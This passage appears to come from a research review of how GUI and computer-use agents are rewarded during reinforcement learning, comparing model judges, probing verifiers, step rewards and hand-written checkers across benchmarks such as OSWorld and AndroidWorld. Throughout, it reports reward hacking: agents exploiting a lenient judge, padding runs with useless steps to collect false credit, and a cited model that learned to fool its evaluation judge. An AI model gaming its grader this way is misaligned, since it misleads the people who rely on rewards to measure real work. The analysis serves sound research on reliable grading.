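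If errors are random, training the smaller judge raises the gap in expected advantage from 1.2 to 1.8 at a success rate of 10%, close to the 2.0 of Claude Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 80%, training lowers the gap from 1.8 to 1.6. But these figures don't account for the agent learning to exploit the judge's errors. An agent can easily learn to exploit a judge that accepts 86% of difficult false successes, and this is a stronger reason to reduce leniency.

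A university group could afford to use OS-Shepherd-9B as a grader. Its verdicts for the modest training run that Sun and colleagues priced would cost about $68, compared with thousands of dollars for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

OS-Shepherd-9B was also stricter on other benchmarks. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, it caught far more failures than general-purpose Qwen judges of any size. But when Wan and colleagues tested it on CUAStepBench, it rejected more than a third of the successes. Its F1 score there was 68.4, only slightly higher than the 66.7 that CUAJudge reached with an untrained model of about the same size.

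Like any agreement filter, this one keeps the errors that the strong judges share, and OS-Shepherd may have learned them. Having people label a sample of the unanimous verdicts would show how many are wrong. The filter also left the model with few training runs like those in the hard set.

### Inspecting the application after the run

Some results do not appear in any screenshot, such as the compressed image's file size in the earlier example, or the exported budget.pdf if the agent never opens it. A judge with access to the machine can check such results directly.

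*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such facts latent state, which includes file contents, application settings and the activity of background processes. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier system, ProRe, in which one model decides what to check and a second agent operates the application to find out. ProRe then checks whether the findings are consistent with claims drawn from the run. They think ProRe relies too heavily on this probing, which is slow and often unnecessary when the record already contains the answer.

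Their own system, VAGEN, starts with the cheapest evidence. A language model first summarizes what was on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out the agent's plans and its analysis of its own progress. A second model, the verifier, then works through up to three stages:

1. It reads the summary and the final screenshot, and gives a verdict if the result is clear.
2. If not, it calls up earlier screenshots.
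3. If these are not enough, it runs shell commands or Python code on the machine, or operates the application itself.

If the task is to buy a book, the verifier might open the shop's order page and look for the title. It has no command line on Android, so it can only use the screen there. It reports low, medium or high confidence along with its verdict.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified as the agent and gave the correct verdict 83.1% of the time as the verifier. On AndroidWorld, the figures were 62.1% and 93.1%. Cui and colleagues conclude that checking a task is easier than doing it. This is plausible, but the two percentages aren't comparable, because a coin toss would give the right verdict half the time, while random actions would almost never complete a task. If they scored the verdicts against the benchmarks' own checkers, some verdicts counted as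 wrong may also be checker errors.

Probing takes a lot of machine time. The verifier took an average of 17.4 steps on OSWorld-Verified, while the agent took 28.5 to do the task. Checking every run this way would add about 60% more steps, and each virtual machine would have to stay open until the verifier finished.

A probe can also alter what it is meant to measure. Opening an unread message marks it as read, and a stray click can change a setting. This matters most when a trainer wants several verdicts on the same run, because each one should start from the same state. Restoring a saved copy of the machine is slow and takes up storage, and repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different result. When Cui and colleagues collect several verdicts, they therefore limit the verifier to actions that only read information, so that they can run the checks one after another on the same machine.

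Some tasks leave nothing for a probe to inspect. If the agent closed an application without saving, its work is lost, though earlier screenshots may still show it. Like checkers, probes cannot grade old recordings. On a real website, a probe can confirm that an order went through, but it cannot cancel the order or restore the shop for the agent's next attempt. Training on purchases or messages therefore still requires test accounts or copies of the sites.

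The final state also reveals little about how the agent reached it. A probe could not detect that an agent had used the wrong workbench to build an object, or had guessed an answer without looking it up. If a correct budget.pdf existed before the run, the probe would find it even if the agent had done nothing. The verifier needs the record of the run, and sometimes a copy of the starting state, to settle such cases.

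If a model writes a check each time it grades an attempt, nobody has to prepare a script for every task. But the model has to identify where the application stores its data, and it may test different things on different runs of the same task. In GRPO, these differences could give one attempt a higher reward than another that was just as good. A trainer could instead have the model write one check per task and apply it to all eight attempts. Any mistake in that check would then recur in every group for the task, so the check would need the same testing as a hand-written one.

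## Rewards for individual steps

Most of the graders described so far give a whole run a single reward, which can hide where the run went wrong. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in a 50-step travel booking until step 40, when it picks the wrong return date. With an outcome reward of 0, GRPO treats the 39 correct actions the same as the mistake.

A step reward could credit the first 39 actions and penalise the fortieth after a single run, even if no run in the group succeeded. It could also identify wasted steps. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 Max once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions while stuck on one subgoal. If such a run eventually succeeds, an outcome reward reinforces all 59 steps. The researchers mention step rewards as a possible use of their benchmark but leave this to future work.

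Step rewards also require many more verdicts. A batch of 256 runs with 50 steps each needs 12,800 step verdicts instead of 256 outcome verdicts. At the same error rate, both methods give a wrong reward to about the same number of actions, because a wrong outcome verdict affects every action in its run. The greater danger is that an action can look like progress without bringing the agent closer to finishing.

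### How small credits can outweigh the task

Suppose a task takes ten useful actions. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0.1 for each action that a step judge credits as progress. The judge credits every useful action and, by mistake, 5% of the useless ones. One run finishes the task in ten steps. Another completes eight useful actions, then takes 292 useless ones and never finishes. The useless actions earn about 292 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 1.46 in false credit, more than the reward of 1 for finishing.

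| Rule for step credit | Success after 10 steps | Failure after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 + 1 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 1.46 = 2.26 |
| Average per step | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.008 |
| Sum, capped at 0.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the trainer adds up the credits for each step, a long failed run can get a higher reward than a successful one. If the grader wrongly credits 5% of useless steps and each credit is worth 0.1, false credit exceeds the reward of 1 for finishing, on average, once a run has more than 1/(0.05 · 0.1) = 200 useless steps. If the agent learns which useless actions earn credit and the false positive rate rises to 50%, the threshold falls to 20 steps.

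Averaging the step credit or capping its total keeps it below the reward for finishing, but both have side effects. Suppose each useful action gets a credit of 0.1. Under averaging, a failed run that stops after one useful action scores 0.1, while a failed run with nine useful actions and one mistake scores 0.09. Under a cap of 0.5, failed runs with five and nine useful actions score the same. Trainers can also give credit for each achievement only the first time the agent reaches it.

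### Step verdicts learned from human labels

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained an Android agent on step rewards, without an outcome reward. Annotators labelled 52,000 actions by whether they helped carry out the instruction. Half the actions came from runs in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps, and half from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone use. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label. The team then trained a copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which also served as the agent, to produce both the explanation and the label.

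During PPO training, the reward for each action was a weighted sum of this judge's verdict and a check of the action's format. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 40.5%. Agents trained on outcome rewards from the benchmark's checkers reached 37.0%, both with PPO and with ARPO, the GRPO method described in the first section.

The 3.5-point lead is a difference of four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also initialized PPO's value model from the trained step judge. If they didn't do the same for the outcome-reward agent, part of the lead may come from better value estimates instead of better rewards. The judge had also learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark environment, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar apps.

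Judges trained on more accurate labels were more accurate. In a check of 100 actions, human labels were 98% accurate, while GPT-4o's were 86% accurate with the original prompt and 92% with an improved one. The judge trained on human labels classified 94.9% of held-out actions correctly, compared with 86.3% for the judge trained on GPT-4o's original labels and 89.7% for the one trained on labels from the improved prompt. When the untrained agent proposed several actions at each step and the judge chose among them, the success rate was 36.2% with the judge trained on human labels and at most 34.4% with the others.

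At 94.9% accuracy, the judge gets every verdict right in 46% of 15-step runs and 7% of 50-step runs, if its errors are independent. Without an outcome reward, the agent may also have a reason to delay finishing the task. If every approved action earns the same reward, fifteen approved actions that leave the task unfinished earn more than five that complete it. Chen and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps during training, which limited what an agent could gain this way.

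### Judging actions before they run

*PRO-CUA* (2026), by Yifei He and colleagues, also relies on step verdicts, but applies them to proposed actions. The agent first attempts tasks, collecting the situations it encounters. In each situation it proposes several combinations of reasoning and action, a process reward model grades them, and the update favours those with higher grades. Only the first stage needs the slow live environment, and situations from failed runs are as usable as those from successful ones.

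On three web benchmarks, this method beat both imitation of filtered runs and step-level reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Wan and colleagues point out that the rule compared the agent's actions with reference actions. The result therefore does not show that step verdicts are better than a checker that examines the final state.

The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), by Ant Group's Venus Team, describes verification at two levels. At the step level, a judge receives the goal, the current screenshot, the agent's reasoning and the intended action, but not the screen that follows. It sorts each action into one of four classes:

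- Correct actions clearly advance the task.
- Exploratory actions are reasonable attempts by an agent that has expressed uncertainty.
- Ineffective actions contribute nothing, such as a click on an inactive area.
- Incorrect actions depart from the task or contradict the agent's own reasoning.

Judging an action before it is carried out avoids blaming it for a page that later fails to load, but the judge has to predict whether the action will work. The exploratory class lets an agent investigate an unfamiliar menu without having the action marked as wrong. However, if exploratory actions earned more reward than incorrect ones, an agent might learn to express doubt before every guess.

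For the whole run, the verifier extracts key points from the task, looks for evidence of each in successive stretches of screenshots, and classifies the run as completed, partial, infeasible or failed. When the system builds a run's verdict from its step verdicts, the run needs at least one valid action specific to the task to count as "partial". Opening apps and scrolling are not enough, which removes one source of easy credit.

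The Venus Team uses the verdicts from the key points to sort data instead of using them directly as training labels. Completed runs enter a high-quality pool, and partial runs go to a review queue for repair. The larger UI-Venus-2 model scores 84.0% on AndroidWorld and 80.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but these scores reflect the entire training recipe, so they don't measure how much the verification contributed.

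### Matching a demonstrated action

Trainers can produce step rewards with fewer resources by using recorded demonstrations. They give the agent a situation from a recording and reward it for choosing the recorded action. In the spreadsheet example, if the demonstrator opened the export dialog through the File menu, an agent that clicks an equally good toolbar button gets 0.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards partially verifiable, because an action that matches is valid but one that doesn't match may also be valid. Suppose the agent samples eight actions in this situation: four use the File menu, three use the toolbar button and one is wrong. GRPO gives the three toolbar clicks an advantage of −1.00, the same as the wrong action.

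Yang and Wu also led OpenWebRL, which trained on live websites, but here they wanted to know when matching recorded actions predicts success in live use. They prove a lower bound:

success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the probability that the agent repeats the demonstrated action in a recorded situation, and η is the probability that it chooses a different valid action, so 1 − M − η is the probability of an invalid action. C, which is at least 1, measures how much more often some situation occurs in the agent's runs than in the recordings. The bound adds up the probabilities of an invalid action over all steps and assumes that a run fails only if it contains an invalid action.

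For a 15-step task with a matching score M of 60%, η of 38% and C of 1, the agent succeeds at least 70% of the time. If training raises M to 70% only by making the agent abandon valid alternatives, η falls to 28% and the lower bound on success stays at 70%. If the agent also drifts into unfamiliar situations and C rises to 4, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees any success.

A KL penalty limits both kinds of change by keeping the agent close to the model that learned from the demonstrations. Many recipes for step-level training omit it, but Yang and colleagues found that a moderate penalty stabilised training and made matching scores a better guide to live performance. As noted earlier, the penalty lowers the final success rate when grading errors are random. Here the errors are systematic, and the penalty helps by limiting how far the agent can adapt to them.

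Yang and colleagues also reduce the penalty for mismatches. They multiply negative advantages by a factor that is smaller when few of the sampled actions match the demonstration, because a mismatch is then weaker evidence of a mistake. This scaling can improve results but is sensitive to its settings.

An action that matches the recorded one can still be incorrect if the recording contains an error. Yang and colleagues report errors in the action type or coordinates in roughly 20% of AndroidControl. They corrected the test data and filtered their training data, partly by dropping actions that another model rarely chose in the same situation. This filter may also remove valid but unusual actions.

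The eight-billion-parameter agent improved from 30.4% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 19.3% to 28.0% on Online-Mind2Web, without training in live environments. The step rewards account for only part of these gains, because the agent was first trained by imitation learning.

### Adding step credit to a checker's verdict

Where a task already has a reliable checker, a trainer can add step rewards to the outcome reward. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ADMIRE. When an attempt succeeds, a language model extracts a list of milestones from it, such as clicking the search button, and revises the list if a later success takes a better route. The software compares the description of each new action with the next milestone on the list. If the two are similar enough, the action earns credit and the software moves on to the following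 milestone, so each milestone is rewarded at most once per run.

In a successful run, ADMIRE gives extra credit only to the actions that reach milestones, so detours get none. In a failed run, it gives every action credit for the share of milestones reached, and adds a bonus for actions that reach one. If the failed booking had reached eight of ten milestones, all 50 of its actions would get a base credit of 0.8 times a weight, including the wrong date at step 40. This base credit ranks the run above one that failed earlier, but does little to identify the mistake. The weight shrinks over training, so the checker's verdict matters more towards the end.

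Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld tasks and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a set of tasks outside the training domain:

| Reward | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Steps only | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
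| Outcome and milestones | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Step rewards alone beat outcome rewards in two of the four columns and did worse in the other two. Combining step and outcome rewards gave the best result in all four. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, where the 7B model scored 14.3% (3 of 21 tasks) before training, 9.5% (2 of 21) with outcome rewards and 19.0% (4 of 21) with ADMIRE. These counts are too small to support a conclusion.

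Removing the credit for partial progress from failed runs caused the largest drop. Replacing the updated milestones with fixed ones written by people lowered the 7B model's average over the two benchmarks only from 52.6% to 52.2%. A milestone list can undervalue an agent that reaches the goal by another route. The matching also relies on descriptions of actions, so an action whose description fits a milestone may earn credit even if it had no effect.

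*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid relying on a fixed route. A model lists items from the instruction that should be visible on screen, such as a contact's name, and tracks them through the run. Each item has a score that equals the model's confidence when the item is visible and fades when it is not. Steps with high or changing scores become candidates. To check a candidate, the model reads other screenshots that show the same items, however far away in the run, and accepts the step only if it establishes a new fact relevant to the task.

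Each action's step reward combines the visibility scores, weighted 0.4, with the verdict on whether it was a key step, weighted 0.6. The final advantage is

A = (outcome reward, normalised) + 0.5 · (step reward, normalised)

In a group with two successes out of eight, an action in a failed run starts with an advantage of −0.58. If its step reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average, the step term adds 0.75. The total is then 0.17, so the algorithm reinforces the action even though the run failed. If every run in the group fails, only the step term remains, so the agent can still learn, but nothing offsets the step judge's errors.

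Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld with four step rewards. One came from GUI-Critic-R1, a model that judges single actions from a short context. The other three used a 27-billion-parameter model as the judge.

| Step reward | Success rate | Average step reward, successful runs | Average step reward, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 54.3% | | |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 56.0% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
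| ADMIRE | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| OS-Themis | 60.3% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| StainFlow | 62.3% | 0.81 | 0.39 |

StainFlow leads the outcome reward alone by about nine tasks, but it leads OS-Themis by only about two. Hao and colleagues regard a large gap between the last two columns as a sign of a good step reward. Their results give this little support, since OS-Themis had the smallest gap but produced the second-best agent.

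A version that rewarded only the visibility of relevant items gave failed runs an average reward of 0.62, and its agent reached 56.0%. An agent can keep the right contact on screen without ever sending the message. Hao and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 1.5 for the step term, and 0.5 worked best.

### Averaging step scores over the run

SeekJudge replaces the checker with a model for both the run and its steps. The model gives the run a score between 0 and 1 and sorts each step into one of nine classes. Completing a subgoal scores +0.15, correcting an earlier error +0.05, an ordinary correct step 0, a detour or pointless repetition −0.05, and a harmful action or false claim of completion −0.15. The reward is the run's score plus twice the average step score. Averaging keeps the step term between −0.30 and +0.30 and means that a run earns nothing extra for being longer.

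Wan and colleagues tested the parts of this reward by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in the presentation program Impress. OSWorld's checkers measured success on separate test tasks:

| SeekJudge reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 35.94% |
| Continuous score | 33.62% |
| Continuous score and average step score | 38.84% |

The step term added 5.2 points to the continuous score, but the full reward was 2.9 points better than a plain pass-or-fail reward. Repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 3. The 5.2-point gain is therefore suggestive, but the 2.9-point gain could be chance.

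Wan and colleagues also tried giving each action its own step score in addition to the run's reward. Compared with averaging, this changed UI-TARS's test success by −1.7 points on Chrome tasks, +1.5 on Impress tasks and −10.0 on operating-system tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the changes were −4.9, +10.3 and −4.6 points on Chrome, operating-system and Impress tasks, respectively. The mean change over the six comparisons was −1.6 points.

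Errors in the step verdicts may explain why the more precise credit did not help. On the difficult runs in CUAStepBench, SeekJudge found 33% of the harmful steps, and 45% of the steps it flagged were harmful. It therefore approved about 96% of the good steps and 67% of the harmful ones, which gives a J of about 0.29. Since only about 9% of the steps were harmful, a judge that approved every step would have been just as accurate.

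Averaging the scores across a run's steps limits the effect of each mistake. If the judge labels a harmful action as a completed subgoal, the reward for a 15-step run rises by 2 · 0.30/15 = 0.04. When each action also gets its own score, the same mistake adds another 0.60 to that action's reward.

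## Trained agents compared under different reward sources

Researchers can find out which grader trains the best agent by training the same agent several times, changing only the source of the reward, and testing every version in the same way. Few have done this for GUI agents, and most of those studies don't include an agent trained on hand-written checkers. Wan and colleagues included such an agent when they tested SeekJudge.

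### Four rewards on OSWorld

They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the operating system (OS), with a separate agent for each combination of model, domain and reward. Each domain had 12 to 24 training tasks and about as many test tasks. After every 15 of the 75 updates, the agent attempted the test tasks three times, and OSWorld's checkers scored the attempts. The table gives average success over these five tests and average success on the training tasks, which the checkers also scored.

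| Model | Reward | Chrome | Impress | OS | Test mean | Training mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | Checkers | 12.8% | 30.4% | 25.6% | 22.91% | 46.55% |
| UI-TARS | SeekJudge | 16.2% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 27.99% | 38.86% |
| UI-TARS | CUAJudge | 13.9% | 33.5% | 26.1% | 24.50% | 37.72% |
| UI-TARS | OS-Themis | 10.1% | 32.5% | 25.0% | 22.53% | 17.56% |
| Qwen | Checkers | 14.5% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 30.15% | 56.15% |
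| Qwen | SeekJudge | 20.6% | 50.1% | 24.2% | 31.63% | 48.91% |
| Qwen | CUAJudge | 14.2% | 40.6% | 20.6% | 25.11% | 45.49% |
| Qwen | OS-Themis | 11.0% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 25.63% | 42.76% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with checkers in five of the six settings, and by 3.3 points on average. Wan and colleagues estimate the standard error of this lead at 1.15 points, based on three pairs of repeated runs. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary, and allowing for that, the 95% interval for the lead is about −0.4 to 7 points. The spread of the six differences gives a similar interval. The result favours SeekJudge but is not conclusive. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks, and the OS domain had only 12 tasks.

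The test scores are averaged over all of training, so they favour rewards that work quickly. Agents trained with SeekJudge were ahead at all five tests, but those trained with checkers were still improving steadily. Agents trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis scored lower at the end than they had after 15 updates.

Training with rewards from the checkers gave the highest success on the training tasks, more than seven points above training with SeekJudge for both models. This is unsurprising, since the same checkers also scored the agents. But the advantage did not carry over to new tasks. With eight tasks per update, an agent trained on each Chrome task about 26 times and each OS task 50 times, making eight attempts each time. It may have learned details that satisfied the checkers on those few tasks but did not help on others. A larger set of training tasks would make this less likely.

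The checkers also score the test, so any bias probably works against SeekJudge, because an agent that learns a valid solution the checkers don't list gets no credit for it. When Cui and colleagues had people review one agent's runs on OSWorld-Verified, they found no failures among the runs the checkers accepted, but 34 successes among the roughly 160 the checkers rejected.

SeekJudge differs from the checkers in accuracy, but it also gives a graded score, so it can rank eight failed attempts, which a pass-or-fail checker cannot do. Wan and colleagues separated the effects of accuracy and graded scoring only for Impress with UI-TARS, the setting where SeekJudge had its largest lead. There, the checkers reached 30.4%, a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge 35.9%, and the full reward 38.8%. Different verdicts may therefore explain 5.5 points of the 8.4-point lead, although 5.5 points is only about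 twice the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

SeekJudge also relied partly on the checkers. Its model rates each run on several scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and a small regression converts the ratings into a score. For training, Wan and colleagues fitted this regression to about 1,000 of the untrained agent's runs, labelled by OSWorld's checkers. CUAJudge and OS-Themis were not tuned this way. With a regression fitted to other data, SeekJudge reached 36.5% on Impress with UI-TARS, still above CUAJudge's 33.5%.

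*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge the final screenshot of a successful run, with the relevant elements marked, as a reference. The judge was over 90% accurate on more than 300 recorded runs. Training with the judge's rewards raised success on AndroidWorld from 26.7% to 30.2%, while training with the benchmark's checkers raised it to 32.8%, a difference of three tasks out of 116. In an earlier comparison on the same benchmark, training with GUI-Shepherd's step judge led to four more solved tasks than training with checkers.

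### Comparisons among model judges

Other studies compare model judges with one another and with the untrained agent, but don't train an agent on rewards from checkers. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, a difference between the two judges of 14 of 361 tasks. Both can probe the application. Judges that only read the record of an attempt also improved the agent, but by less.

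Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 96 Android tasks. With OS-Themis as the judge, success on AndroidWorld rose from 45.3% to 51.3% for the smaller model and from 47.6% to 54.7% for the larger one. With ZeroGUI instead, using the same underlying judge model, success rose to 46.1% and 51.7%.

Xiong and colleagues trained the agent MAI-UI-8B on MobileWorld, another phone benchmark. It reached 23.9% with AdaptRubric, 4.23 points above a starting score of 19.7% taken from another paper. It reached 23.1% with the judge from DigiRL and 22.2% with each of ZeroGUI and OS-Themis. MobileWorld has 117 tasks, so the scores under the four judges differ by at most two tasks. AdaptRubric may also have had an advantage, because the researchers developed its rubrics partly on MobileWorld runs.

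Chance could explain many of these differences. Li and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Sumyk and Kosovan (in their test of corrected rewards) report one score per set-up. Xiong and colleagues report a margin of ±0.85 points, or one task, for AdaptRubric but none for the other judges.

*VeriCUA* (2026) tests whether training a judge to probe applications also helps the agent. The agent solved 43.9% of tasks at least once in four attempts before training, 45.7% after training with an untrained version of the judge, and 47.1% after training with the trained version. On tasks that involve several applications, the corresponding figures were 17.6%, 20.3% and 23.0%. The percentages imply 280 tasks in all, so the agent solved four more tasks with the trained judge than with the untrained one. The trained judge also probed less often and missed fewer successes.

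The experiments with VAGEN and *VeriCUA* are training studies of agentic verification, in which the judges act as agents themselves, although Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, write that no such studies exist yet. The experiments compare whole systems, so they can't show which kinds of judging error harmed training. Finding that out would take a GUI experiment with planted errors, like those in coding and arithmetic.

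### Why OS-Themis won one comparison and lost another

Agents trained with rewards from OS-Themis performed best in the study by Li and colleagues but had the lowest average in the one by Wan and colleagues. These results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues showed that agents trained with OS-Themis outperformed the untrained agent and agents trained with two other judges, but they could still do worse than agents trained with checkers or SeekJudge.

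The platform also differed. Running on Qwen3-VL-8B, OS-Themis judged 85.6% of recorded Android runs correctly but only 77.2% of Ubuntu runs. It accepted 79% of the successful runs on Android and 67% on Ubuntu. Wan and colleagues used this model for OS-Themis in their offline tests and probably in training too. Li and colleagues got similar agents whether the judge was the small model or a much larger one, so the judge's size alone is unlikely to explain the conflict.

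Strictness probably did more harm in the OSWorld experiment. Before training had changed the agent much, OS-Themis accepted Qwen runs at a rate 17 percentage points lower than the checkers did. The UI-TARS agents trained with OS-Themis averaged 17.6% on their own training tasks, compared with 46.6% for those trained with checkers, which suggests the OS-Themis agents learned very little from the reward.

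Whether an agent writes out its reasoning may also affect how it is graded. On the web runs collected by Lù and colleagues, OS-Themis accepted only 39% to 54% of successful runs, depending on the underlying model. Li and colleagues explain that many of those runs contained actions without written reasoning, which their system is designed to use. Nobody has tested whether this affected the UI-TARS runs.

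### Accuracy on recorded runs and gains from training

The next table lists each judge's accuracy on recorded runs and the gain of the agent trained with its rewards. The AndroidWorld gains are averages over the two models.

| Test after training | Judge | Accuracy on recorded runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | ProRe | 88.4% | 8.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | VAGEN | 93.4% | 11.9 |
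| AndroidWorld | SEAgent | 55.9% | 2.5 |
| AndroidWorld | ZeroGUI, 235B | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| AndroidWorld | OS-Themis, 8B | 85.6% | 5.7 |
| AndroidWorld | OS-Themis, 235B | 92.3% | 6.6 |
| MobileWorld | OS-Themis | 78.7% | 2.5 |
| MobileWorld | DigiRL | 78.7% | 3.4 |
| MobileWorld | ZeroGUI | 83.3% | 2.5 |
| MobileWorld | AdaptRubric | 84.0% | 4.2 |

In each study, the agent trained with the most accurate judge performed best. This was also true when Wan and colleagues compared three model judges. SeekJudge had the highest F1 score on the difficult runs in CUAStepBench, followed by CUAJudge and OS-Themis, and the agents trained with them ranked in the same order on average.

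Among judges below the best one, accuracy is only loosely linked to how much the trained agent improves. SEAgent's judge is the very strict model discussed earlier, which was trained on Chrome tasks. On recorded Android runs, it accepted 18% of the successes and about 3% of the failures, for a J of 0.15. ZeroGUI's J on the same runs was about 0.64. The two judges produced the same average gain, although if errors were random, an agent trained with SEAgent's judge should have learned much more slowly. ZeroGUI's gain was 0.8 points for one model and 4.1 for the other, so these experiments are too noisy to rank judges with much confidence.

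Improving a judge that is already fairly accurate may do little for the agents trained with it. When Li and colleagues replaced the 8B model inside OS-Themis with the 235B one, the error rate on Android runs fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, but the trained agents improved by only 0.4 and 1.3 points. When they instead enlarged the training set from 96 to 1,024 tasks, the smaller agent gained another 4.3 points and reached 55.6%. They also added a KL penalty in the larger run, so the extra tasks may not account for the whole gain.

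The accuracies in the table cover all platforms. On Android runs alone, ZeroGUI, OS-Themis and AdaptRubric were within one point of each other, which is another reason to expect only small differences between the agents on MobileWorld.

In mathematics too, large gains in a grader's accuracy have sometimes improved the trained model only slightly. Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, a model trained to check answers, which is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify. Using xVerify as the reward added only 0.8 points. Backing up a rule with a model added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. In another experiment they review, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard test than specialised reward models but trained better models.

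A poor grader can still limit or reverse a model's progress. Plesner and colleagues also trained on coding problems with real model verifiers. Training with a four-billion-parameter verifier stalled at a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. Similarly, the judges mentioned earlier that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, attributes the loose link to training itself. A verifier can agree with people on ordinary runs but fail on the runs that training pushes the robot towards. CUAJudge drifted in this way on the Qwen runs, where its acceptance rate rose 25 points more than the checkers' did. Its accuracy on recorded runs would not have revealed this. OS-Themis hardly drifted, but the agent trained with it was equally poor. Its main problem was probably that it rejected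 successful runs, which measuring drift during training would not have revealed.

### What a training comparison should report

A study should therefore measure the grader's false positive and false negative rates on the agent's own runs at the start and end of training. A single measurement can miss errors that grow during training. In the medical experiment described earlier, from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of its verdicts before training, but its wrong credits then increased by similar amounts in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

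These measurements should come with confidence intervals. A sample of about 100 failed runs would reveal drift as large as CUAJudge's, but detecting a change of a few percentage points would take many more labels.

The study also needs a measure of success that does not come from the grader supplying the reward. In OpenWebRL's judge comparison, the untrained judge gave high rewards to an agent that did worse on the benchmark. Using a stronger judge to measure success may not be enough. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training tolerates erroneous rewards. It uses one model to supply rewards and a stronger one to evaluate the result, but cautions that agreement between them does not establish correctness. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which a model trained with reasoning judges learned to write text that fooled the stronger judge used for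 evaluation.

A practical way to measure success on GUI tasks is to use an automatic checker and have people review the runs it rejects, as Cui and colleagues did. People should also inspect a sample of the accepted runs, because an agent may have learned to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the final and the best checkpoint, which would show whether an agent improved and then declined. They also recommend a control trained on random rewards. This control matters because Qwen models have improved under random rewards in mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

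Comparing rewards requires several training runs with each one. If repeated runs vary as much as those of Wan and colleagues, a study needs about seven runs per reward for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. It would need more than sixty to have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is about the size of the gain from the larger OS-Themis judge. Researchers can pool runs across several models and domains, as Wan and colleagues did, but each of those runs took about a day on eight A100 GPUs.
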